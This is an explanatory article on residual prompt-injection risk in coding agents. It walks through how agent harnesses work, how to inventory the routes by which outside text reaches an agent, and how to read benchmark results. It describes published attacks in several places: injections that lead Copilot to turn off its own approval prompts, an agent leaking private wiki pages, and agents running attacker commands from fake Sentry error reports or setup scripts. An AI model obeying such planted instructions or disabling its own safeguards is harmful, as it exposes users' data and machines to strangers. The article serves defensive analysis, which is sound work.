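# Unknown prompt injections in coding agents: what risk remains after the known attacks are blocked

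## What prompt injection is, and why coding agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker gets an instruction into the text that the model processes, and the model follows it as though it came from the software's developer or user. The term dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually a person typing into a chatbot. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits software with some independence, so an injected instruction can do more harm than it could in a chatbot. Much of what the agent reads also comes from people its user doesn't know.

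Companies that build coding agents test them against known attacks and patch them against the ones that succeed. How much this helps depends on how the attack works, which depends on how the agent works.

### The model and the harness

Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", describes a coding agent as "LLM + system prompt + tools in a loop". The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and asks for permission. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses.

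Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for OpenAI's harness. The harness first assembles a prompt from the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model answers either with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back, now longer. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a closing message. Each new prompt contains the old one unchanged, so a file that the agent read at the third step is still in front of the model at the fortieth, unless the harness has by then condensed the older material to save space. (It has to do so sooner or later, because the context window, the amount of text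 a model can process at once, is finite.)

According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a tool call changes nothing on disk until the harness runs the tool. The harness can therefore refuse the call or ask the user first, and a setting controls how often it asks. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic, the user approves file edits and shell commands one by one. In automatic mode, a classifier, a second program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. Recent versions start in automatic mode when a developer opens an ordinary terminal session. The agent's commands can include any that the user could run.

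### One harmless session

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the model issues a call to run the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. In the second, the model reads auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, it sends the user a one-line report.

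There was no attack in this example, but the user wrote only one sentence of the text that the model processed. Anthropic wrote the system prompt and the descriptions of the built-in tools. Colleagues probably wrote most of auth.ts and the project's standing instructions, a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. In an open-source project, outside contributors wrote some of those lines, including comments. A program printed the test output, but people chose its wording. The test names come from whoever wrote the tests, and the error messages often come from the developers of packages that the project depends on.

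A coding agent tends to read more material when a bug is harder to fix. *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026), an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, gives the example of a misused API, where the agent might consult the repository, search public documentation and read a GitHub issue before it changes the code. Anyone with an account can open an issue on most public repositories. Human developers read the same material, but they discount outdated blog posts and strange advice, and they take more care when the possible damage is greater. HiddenLayer doubts that models do this reliably, because their training rewards them for being helpful and following instructions. It still doesn't recommend giving the agent less context, because the agent's usefulness depends on it.

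### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the agent reads while working, which the agent then follows. The attacker plants it without access to the user's machine or session. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) represent the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is everything fetched during the task, including documents, web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and treat d as material to work on. The attacker's text is in u in a direct injection and in d in an indirect one.

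Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of these attacks in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues argued that once an application retrieves outside text, a stranger can control it remotely through that text, and they compared processing the text to running a stranger's code. They sorted the possible harms into categories from computer security, including data theft, fraud, intrusion and denial of service, and demonstrated examples on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications built on GPT-4. They showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded.

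Their one test on programming tools found only a weak effect. They planted text in a software package to see whether it could alter the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool. It could, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger applications. This result offers little reassurance about current agents, which open whole files by themselves and run commands. The Copilot of early 2023 suggested lines for a person to accept and saw only the snippets its software selected.

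Planted instructions also appear outside the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, roughly one in 100,000. They also cite a Google measurement showing that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Even a rate of one in 100,000 matters, because attackers choose where to plant injections.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore planted instructions

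Vendors mark the text. In OpenAI's system, Bolin explains, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Vendors' published rules generally give tool outputs and web pages no authority. The model receives these labels as more text in the same stream. Training teaches it to give them weight, but no mechanism inside the model prevents a sentence in a tool output from influencing the next action. Tool outputs have to influence the agent's actions to be useful.

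Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels affect the way a model represents text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label was present. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, run through gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The classifier's scores depended on how the text sounded and hardly changed with the labels. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words.

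One chat about gardening would be weak evidence alone, and a classifier of this kind can detect a signal that the model never uses. But Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, which succeeded 2% of the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. Another of their experiments, on chat models, is harder to dismiss as mere correlation. When they reworded planted text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

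Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may resist a planted instruction. It may detect that the text came from a tool, or the text may resemble attacks from its training. The first kind of resistance would extend to an attack nobody has seen before, but the second might not. They think current defences rely mostly on resemblance, and a good score on familiar attacks could come from either kind.

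### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles an older problem called SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and many early websites built their queries by pasting a visitor's input straight into the command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could then make the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, and the database treats that input only as a value. Developers don't need to predict what attackers will type, so this protects against new attacks that a list of known ones would miss.

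In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against waiting for language models to get an equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that the SQL remedy works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Detectors, special training and markers around outside text try to add a distinction between commands and other text that the technology lacks. They may lower the odds of a successful attack. David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways.

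The NCSC piece describes SQL injection as now rare on websites, but the MITRE Corporation still ranked it second in its 2025 list of dangerous software weaknesses. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because SQL injection persists where developers neglect an existing remedy, whereas no such remedy exists for prompt injection.

A coding agent also differs from a database in that it sometimes needs to obey the text it reads, whereas a database never needs to obey a value. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. That line is content to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out what the document says. Such documents are common in programming. A contributor's guide that says to run the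 formatter before committing is outside text with an instruction in it, and most users would want the agent to comply. So even if every sentence were correctly labelled with its author, the model would still have to judge what its user had authorised.

David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. With a language model, on this view, they have to plan for residual risk, meaning the chance of a successful attack and the harm it would do after the chosen defences are in place, and keep models out of systems that cannot tolerate that risk. This is a judgement about a young technology, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" that the problem will never be fully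 fixed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published the same month about its browser agent, made a similar judgement, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Restrictions that the harness enforces outside the model can still rule out particular actions, whatever the model has read.

### Route, wording and action

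A known case is an attack that someone has already recorded, with a specific route, wording and intended action. The route is how outside text reaches the model, such as through a source file, a manual page or an error log. Damianakis and Psounis divide attacks similarly, into delivery, construction and request. The split is useful because a new attack can change one part of a known case and keep the rest, and defences tend to check one part.

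Some defences limit what text from untrusted sources can cause the agent to do. Chang and colleagues point out that such a defence can miss an instruction that reaches the agent indirectly, by first being saved in its long-term memory. When the agent reads its memory in a later session, the instruction may be labelled as trusted, so the defence would not limit it even when working as designed.

The wording has by far the most room to vary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Damianakis and Psounis calculate, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts only 50 tokens long. An attacker wants the text x with the highest chance of success,

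sup Pr(the attack succeeds | x), taken over every possible x,

whereas a test on known cases estimates that chance for a finite list. Sampling error aside, the worst result on the list is a floor under the true worst case. It is never a ceiling. The huge number does exaggerate the defender's plight, since nearly all those texts are gibberish, and even purposeful attempts mostly fail: in two public competitions about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. Damianakis and Psounis think that working injections cluster around a modest number of strategies, which a defender could hope to learn. They also suspect that small changes to one known attack rarely lead to a different strategy, so a thousand variants of an old attack may say little about a new one. And the strategies shift. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real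 attacks increasingly look like social engineering, the confidence trickster's craft, and less like blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions.

An injection can also alter the action the user asked for. When the user wants an invoice summarised, planted text can make the agent report $50 instead of the $500 on the invoice. A monitor that looks for commands outside the user's task will miss this, although it will catch an agent that starts making payments.

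Chang and colleagues found that a model can resist every attack in a set of test cases and still fail when those cases are rewritten. They took 40 cases from the office-assistant tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark. A recent OpenAI model had resisted every attack on these tasks without extra protection. They then had another model rewrite the cases so that the planted instruction depended on a condition, stayed on the subject of the user's task, and altered only the content of actions the agent would take anyway. The same unprotected model failed in seven of the 40 rewritten cases (17.5%). With added defences, the number of failures ranged from one to eight. The sample was small, the tasks did not involve programming, and the rewriting changed several properties at once, so the experiment does not show which change caused the failures.

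A developer who has blocked every known attack has therefore blocked only certain combinations of route, wording and action. The remaining risk depends on which other combinations still work, how likely an attacker is to find one, and how much harm the agent could then do.

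## Listing what the agent reads: code, documentation and logs

Nobody can list every possible wording of a prompt injection, so a developer who wants to know what risk remains can start by listing the routes through which text reaches the agent. Routes are the easiest part of an attack to list because there are a limited number of them, and the agent's harness and tools determine most of them. For each route, the developer should record who can write to it, why the agent needs it, and what would go wrong if a filter removed suspicious text from it.

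A developer can list what the agent reads by following a session from beginning to end. The developer first notes what the harness loads before the user types anything, then goes through the tools the agent can call and notes what text each one can return. The owner of a source may not be the only one who can write to it. For example, a company owns its error log, but a visitor to its website can trigger a new entry.

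*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of published attacks, ranks attackers by what they can do. The weakest can post issues, leave comments and publish web pages. Stronger ones can also publish tools for agents to connect to, and the strongest can also interfere with network traffic. Routes open to the weakest attackers deserve the most attention because so many people can use them.

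The table applies this method to the session described earlier, in which an agent fixed the failing tests in auth.ts. It assumes an open-source project with a public website and a few connected services.

| Route | Who can write to it | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Source files and tests | Colleagues, and outside contributors whose changes a maintainer accepted | To find the fault and change the code |
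| Instruction files that the harness loads automatically | Anyone who can get a change into the repository | To learn the project's commands and conventions |
| Installed packages | Their developers, and the developers of packages that those depend on | To call their functions correctly |
| Manuals and web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can edit or comment | To look up unfamiliar software |
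| Issues and comments | On most public repositories, anyone with an account | To learn what the bug is |
| Pull request titles and descriptions | Whoever proposes the change | To review the change |
| Test and build output | The developers of the tests, the packages and the build tools | To see whether an edit worked |
| Error reports from the live website | Sometimes anyone on the internet | To find out why the software crashed |
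| Descriptions of connected tools | The developer of each tool | To choose a tool and use it properly |

### Code and configuration

An agent that fixes a bug has to read the code around it, and often the code of the packages the project depends on. Even in a private project, where colleagues wrote most of the surrounding code, strangers wrote most of the package code. When a developer downloads an unfamiliar repository and asks the agent to get it running, strangers wrote all the code the agent reads.

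Files that hold the project's standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and .cursorrules, need their own entry in the list. The agent treats them as guidance from the project's owners, but anyone whose change passes review can alter them. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that teams often merge changes to these files with a one-line summary and no real scrutiny, and that reviewers habitually skip the hidden directories where settings for connected tools tend to be. Hyrax has a commercial interest in the subject, but a team can easily check the claim against its own project history.

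Attacks through these files have often worked in tests. Maloyan and Namiot report results from AIShellJack, a testing framework that Liu, Zhao and colleagues built in 2025 to plant instructions in rules files. Success rates for its 314 attacks varied by goal, from 41% for attempts to gain lasting access to the machine to 84% for attempts to steal data.

Users can also install skills from elsewhere, which are packages of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Maloyan and Namiot compared the skills and extensions of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI Codex. They found that only Copilot's went through any review before publication, and they describe that review as cursory.

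Filtering does not suit this group of routes. An instruction file consists of instructions, so a filter that removed them would leave nothing useful. Ordinary code contains comments that tell the next programmer what to change or leave alone, and a project that defends against attacks needs examples of attacks in its tests. If a filter deleted one of these harmless lines, the agent would be working from a copy that differed from the file on disk.

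Even removing every comment would not be enough. Maloyan and Namiot describe XOXO, a technique that Storek, Gupta and colleagues published in 2025. It changes what an AI assistant does after reading code by altering the code in ways that don't affect how it runs, so a filter would find no suspicious sentence.

The broadest public case involving configuration is IDEsaster, a set of more than 30 vulnerabilities that the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed in December 2025 after about six months of work. An IDE (integrated development environment) is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs, and Marzouk studied IDEs with AI agents in them. According to The Hacker News (2025), the affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro.dev, GitHub Copilot, Zed.dev, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Of the vulnerabilities, 24 had received CVE identifiers, which are entries in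 a public catalogue of software flaws. (Maloyan and Namiot write of more than 30 CVEs, perhaps because they counted every vulnerability as one.)

The IDEsaster attacks begin with an injection, which can arrive in several ways, and then use a legitimate feature of the editor to steal data or run code. Maloyan and Namiot describe an example from GitHub Copilot in which the planted text was in an issue or a code comment that the developer had asked Copilot to look at. Copilot could write to its own settings, and the injection led it to turn off the approval requests that normally precede its actions. Any later injection could then run commands without asking the user. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 by requiring an explicit action from the user to turn on automatic approval.

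This patch protected the setting, but Copilot still had to read issues and comments. The inventory should therefore record whether the agent can write to a configuration file, as well as which people can. A file that is otherwise editable only by trusted colleagues is less trustworthy if the agent can edit it, because a stranger may be able to steer the agent into changing it.

### Documentation, issues and pull requests

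Documentation describes software that the agent's training covered poorly or that has changed since. Issues describe problems in a project. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project, and its description gives the purpose of the change, which a reviewer can't always tell from the code.

Like the contributor's guide mentioned earlier, all of these contain legitimate instructions, such as the steps for reproducing a bug in a bug report. If a filter removed these instructions, the agent would lose the part of the text it most needed. Maloyan and Namiot also list images as possible carriers, such as screenshots and diagrams that contain instructions. A filter that checks only text would miss instructions in images, but an agent that refused all images could not see the misplaced button a user was reporting.

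*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which researchers planted instructions in the description of a pull request on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. The website did not display this text to human reviewers, but Microsoft's official server for connecting AI agents to Azure DevOps passed it to the agent. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for giving models access to outside tools and data.

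The attacker in the demonstration had access to only one project. When a developer asked an agent to review the attacker's pull request, the agent used the developer's permissions to retrieve confidential pages from a second project's wiki, then posted them in the pull request. Each action looked authorised because the developer had permission to perform it.

Microsoft already had a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. The tools that returned wiki pages and build pipelines used it, but the tool that returned pull request descriptions did not. According to Underhill, Microsoft acknowledged the report and assigned it a priority. Underhill mentions no patch, and says the researchers think spotlighting makes injection harder but does not rule it out.

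The inventory needs a line for each kind of text that the Azure DevOps server can return. A single line for the whole service, marked "spotlighting applied", would have been wrong. The case also shows why treating a private service as trusted is risky. Everyone who could write to the pull request may have been an employee or a contractor, but the reviewer had access to more than the person who wrote it. The developer should compare what the writer can access with what the agent can access when it reads the text.

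Maloyan and Namiot describe a similar weakness in the MCP server for GitHub. The planted text was in an issue, and the agent could read private repositories because the user's access token covered them all. The server did not require confirmation before the agent read each file. The text presented reading these repositories as necessary for fixing the bug, which gave the agent a plausible reason to comply.

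A filter that removes any text a human reader can't see would have stopped the Azure DevOps demonstration, and it would do little harm to the agent's work. But it would miss attacks that use visible text, such as pull request titles. AuthorityGate (2026) describes research from April 2026 in which the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, steered Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent with text in pull request titles and issue comments.

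### Logs, error reports and other tool output

A coding agent depends on output to know whether its work succeeded. When a test fails, the error message may be the only evidence of the cause.

Logs often contain text that users typed, such as a search term or the name of an uploaded file. They can still seem more trustworthy than a stranger's comment because programs produce them automatically. Error messages can also include commands that a developer would want the agent to run, such as the one that installs a newer version of a package the program needs. A filter that removed commands from error messages would remove many correct fixes. Shortening the log could remove the line that explains the failure, since that line could be anywhere in it.

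Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes in detail an attack through error reports in Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from software in use. A website sends these reports with a credential that is visible in its public code. Sentry considers this safe because the credential lets people send reports but not read any.

Researchers at Tenet Security sent false error reports containing a command presented as advice for fixing the error. When a developer asked Claude Code or Cursor to investigate, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command with the developer's privileges. An attacker could have obtained cloud keys, code repository credentials and the addresses of private repositories. The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, named after Tenet's term for the attack, reports that agents ran the command even when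 told to ignore it.

Tenet Security counted 2,388 exposed organisations. Forkast explains that these organisations had valid credentials that would accept planted reports, so a stranger could write to their error reports whether or not an agent ever read them. The count doesn't measure how many of them had connected an agent to Sentry, and that number could be far smaller.

More than 100 agents acted on the planted errors in what Tenet Security calls controlled testing, though the company also mentions confirmed cases at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. Press coverage gives a success rate of 85%. Forkast reports this rate for Claude Code, while other outlets report it for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together, so readers can't use it to compare products.

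The company also sells a remedy. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, records that Tenet raised $6 million to launch a system that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents. The company argues in its post that the attack can now be caught only at the agent's runtime, which is where such a product would operate. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about that claim, but it casts less doubt on the attack route, because Sentry intends the credential to be public.

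Sentry learned of the problem on 3 June and added a content filter, but a broader fix remains difficult, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that the filter looks for one specific string from the demonstration. If so, it blocks a known case but leaves the route open to other wordings. Sentry could hardly close the route entirely, because its customers need it to accept error reports from unknown browsers.

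Coding agents also read error messages from programs on the developer's own machine. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), a report for Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, describes a June 2026 demonstration against Claude Code that used such a message. A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's setup notes and an error message from one of its packages both pointed to the same routine setup command, and Claude Code ran it to clear the error. The command fetched a further instruction from outside the repository and executed it, which gave the attacker control of the machine with all of the developer's privileges.

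The attack passed through documentation, program output and code, so it belongs to all three groups. Someone who inspected each part separately would have found little wrong, because the setup notes were ordinary, the error message was accurate, and the repository did not contain the harmful command. A human developer who followed the same notes would also have lost control of the machine. Hall and Engelbrecht advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool recommends. They report no response from Anthropic. They also give no success rate, so their account shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

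Claude Code never read the harmful command, because the setup script fetched it and ran it directly. An inventory limited to what the model reads would have missed that step, so the inventory should also cover what the agent's commands download and run. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user what a setup command will download and run before it starts, including the contents of any script it calls and anything the script fetches.

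### Why the list stays incomplete

Even a careful inventory goes out of date, because developers keep giving agents new tools. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it had added tools to its remote Azure DevOps server for reading files, listing directories and voting on pull requests, and that more would follow within weeks. The file-reading tool gave agents using that server another source of text, and the voting tool gave them another action that an injection could try to trigger. Microsoft was also adding labels to show which tools only read data, which can destroy it and which interact with outside systems. These labels would help with the inventory, but they don't identify who wrote the text a tool returns.

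Changing a setting can add to what an agent reads, just as a new tool can. In June 2025, OpenAI added internet access to its cloud-based Codex agent for use during tasks. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* notes that OpenAI left this access off by default and let users restrict it to chosen sites. Two teams with the same model and Codex version could therefore need different inventories.

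A tool can also change after a team has approved it. The agent chooses between tools by reading their developers' descriptions, and Microsoft warns that changing a description can alter an agent's behaviour as effectively as changing its system prompt. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* recounts Microsoft's example of an agent that handles invoices. An outside supplier's tool keeps its visible name and summary, but its full description now includes an instruction to collect data on unpaid invoices and send it along with an ordinary request. The user sees the task finish normally. To catch the change, a team would have to record the description when it approves the tool and compare it again after each update.

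People and programs also copy text between places. A developer may paste a stranger's bug report into a code comment, or a script may turn error reports into issues. The text is then in a place that only colleagues can edit, although a stranger wrote it. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the agent itself copied wiki pages into a pull request. The inventory should therefore record where the text in each place usually comes from and who can edit it there. In a large project, nobody is likely to know all the ways text gets copied.

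An agent may reread text it has written, such as its notes, a file it edited earlier or a summary it made when the session grew too long. Chang and colleagues point out that an instruction saved to long-term memory in one session can look trustworthy in the next. Maloyan and Namiot raise a related concern about long sessions, where planted text could have no effect until a relevant task comes up. Clearing the context more often would reduce this risk, but the agent would also forget things it needed. They list this tradeoff as a question for further research.

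The hardest routes to foresee may be old features that only people used to read and agents now read too. The credential for sending error reports to Sentry is public, which was reasonable when only people read the reports, because a stranger who sent a false one could waste only some of a developer's time. Once agents began to read the reports and run commands, strangers could use the same credential to send an agent text that it might follow as instructions. Similarly, text that a website doesn't display was harmless when only people reviewed pull requests, because they never saw it, but agents can read it.

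The same pattern helps explain IDEsaster. *Securing AI coding agents*, a developer's post about the findings, reports that the makers of AI IDEs left the underlying editor out of their threat model, the set of attacks they plan for. The editor's features predated the agent, and their designers had assumed a person would operate them. Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising result was that several attack chains worked on every AI IDE tested. A shared assumption explains such a widespread weakness more easily than separate mistakes at each company.

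Existing features continue to gain AI tools that read their content. On 20 November 2026, Microsoft made Copilot reviews of pull requests generally available in Azure Repos, the part of Azure DevOps that stores code (Hellem, *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos is generally available*, 2026). The July demonstration used a different connection between agents and pull requests, so it does not show that this feature is vulnerable. But a team that turns the feature on has a new entry to add to its inventory, even if its pull requests have not changed.

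### What a catalogue of published attacks leaves out

For a team using the research literature to fill gaps in its own inventory, the most direct help with coding agents is a January 2026 survey by Maloyan and Namiot. It draws on 78 studies selected from 183 search results. The abstract gives totals of 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but the list of contributions a page later gives 31 and 12. Maloyan and Namiot do not explain the difference, so neither total is a firm count even of the published attacks.

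The catalogue is more useful as a checklist. The part on how attacks are delivered has 18 entries: three for instructions the attacker gives the agent directly, eight for repositories, documentation and web pages, and seven for the protocols that connect agents to tools. A team could check whether its agent is exposed to each one.

None of the survey's 18 entries covers logs or error reports. The survey does discuss an attack called Log-To-Leak, but that attack uses a logging tool to send stolen data out, not to deliver the planted text. Five months after the survey appeared, Tenet Security published its demonstration with Sentry. A team that had defended against every delivery method on the survey's list could still have had an agent that trusted error reports from strangers.

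Part of the reason may be that Maloyan and Namiot searched academic databases for work from 2024 and 2025, while security companies often publish on their own websites, as Tenet Security and 0DIN did. A wider search would have found more attacks, but not the unpublished ones. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge this selection bias and note that sophisticated attackers may never disclose the attacks that work for them. A vendor may also fix a flaw without describing it, and there are attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

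The number of known techniques does not show how many remain unknown. A rising total could mean that agents have become more exposed or that more researchers are looking. The total also depends on how finely researchers divide one technique from another, and an attack that works once in a thousand attempts adds as much to it as one that works most of the time.

New routes for injection will keep appearing, so the inventory needs a rule for text from unlisted sources. The cautious rule is to assume that a stranger wrote the text until someone has checked who can write to that source. A team that followed this rule in early 2026 would have distrusted its error reports before anyone published an attack that used them.

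## Reading the result of a test against known attacks

After finding out what an agent reads, a developer needs to know how often it obeys instructions planted there. Most published rates come from static tests, which replay a fixed set of known attacks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack static if its author chose the text independently of the model under test.

The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. A rate near zero may mean that the agent is hard to attack, that the attacks were weak, or that the agent did so little that no attack could have worked. To tell these apart, a reader has to know how the test was built and scored.

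### AgentDojo and its descendants

AgentDojo, the benchmark from which Chang and colleagues took their 40 cases, shows how these tests usually work. The agent operates in a simulated office with email, a calendar, a bank account, travel bookings and a team chat. Each test combines an ordinary request, such as summarising unread emails, with a harmful goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attack text goes where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks whether the email went out or the money moved in the simulated office, so no language model has to judge the outcome. The benchmark also includes tests in which the user openly asks for each harmful goal. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then,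 its failure under attack doesn't show that it resisted.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and described its attacks as relatively simple. The benchmark now has more than 900 combinations. Models and defences have improved a great deal on it. For example, Dhouib and colleagues trained one of Google's Gemma models to behave the same way with and without an injection in its tool outputs, which cut the attack success rate on the benchmark from 39.5% to 1.0%.

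Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from November for a test built on AgentDojo. Reflection AI ran 11 models through 949 attacked episodes each. Its own model, Beam, carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of them, and the worst model did so in 43.4%. No attack succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3. Nemotron 3 Ultra also had a low rate, but it completed only 61% of its tasks without an attack, so its apparent resistance was partly a failure to act. Test makers therefore also report utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

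The 949 episodes differed in the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the test covered a wide range of actions. The wording hardly varied, because every episode used the same message template, in which the attacker poses as the user. Reflection AI warns that a rate of 0% means only that no attack succeeded in these episodes, and that the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

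AgentDojo is now of limited use for comparing the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, with scores too close to perfect to show further progress. AgentDojo's four simulated settings also include no programming, so it doesn't test injections in source files or build output.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

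A more demanding collection comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. The organisers built these 15 from copies of real open-source repositories and parts of real coding sessions. Participants could plant text in places such as comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues think their attack success rates are higher than an agent would face in ordinary use.

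Their definition of success was stricter than AgentDojo's, however. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final message. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the message. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also passed the message check. For estimating damage, 16% is the more useful figure, because telling the user about a stolen credential afterwards doesn't undo the theft.

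The denominator matters even more. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, at 0.5% of attempts, which is closer to what one random attempt would achieve. But in the same set of attempts, at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. This scenario-level rate of 35% is closer to what a crowd of persistent attackers can find.

Gray Swan then turned successful attacks into a static test. The first version had 2,679 attacks across all 41 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a later version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. These scenarios cover coding, other tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Gray Swan selected these attacks because they transferred well, meaning that an attack found on one model also worked on others.

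This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of competition entries would. It also favours general-purpose attacks over those that exploit a weakness of one model, although the second kind may be enough for an attacker who knows which agent a company uses.

### The results of September 2026

Anthropic published these attack success rates on 1 September. The columns show the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, ten or fifteen attempts.

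| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | – | – | 24–53% |

Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.3% in coding, 0.0% in other tool use and 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface. A team with a coding agent that never opens a browser or desktop should therefore use the coding figure, not the overall one.

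Test conditions differed somewhat between developers. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defences against prompt injection, but with filters that pass some requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model. These filters passed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to Claude Opus 4.8, so its coding result reflects both models. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. These differences could change the order of models with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 24%.

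The figures describe a model that Anthropic has since superseded with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The benchmark covers the first half of 2026, and Gray Swan held further competitions in July and August, so attackers have had time to find attacks that the benchmark lacks.

### From one attempt to many

Fable 5.1 failed in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

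1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.0007, the chance of at least one success is about 0.7% in 10 attempts, 1.05% in 15, and 50% in 1,000. The figures for 10 and 15 attempts are in line with the published ones.

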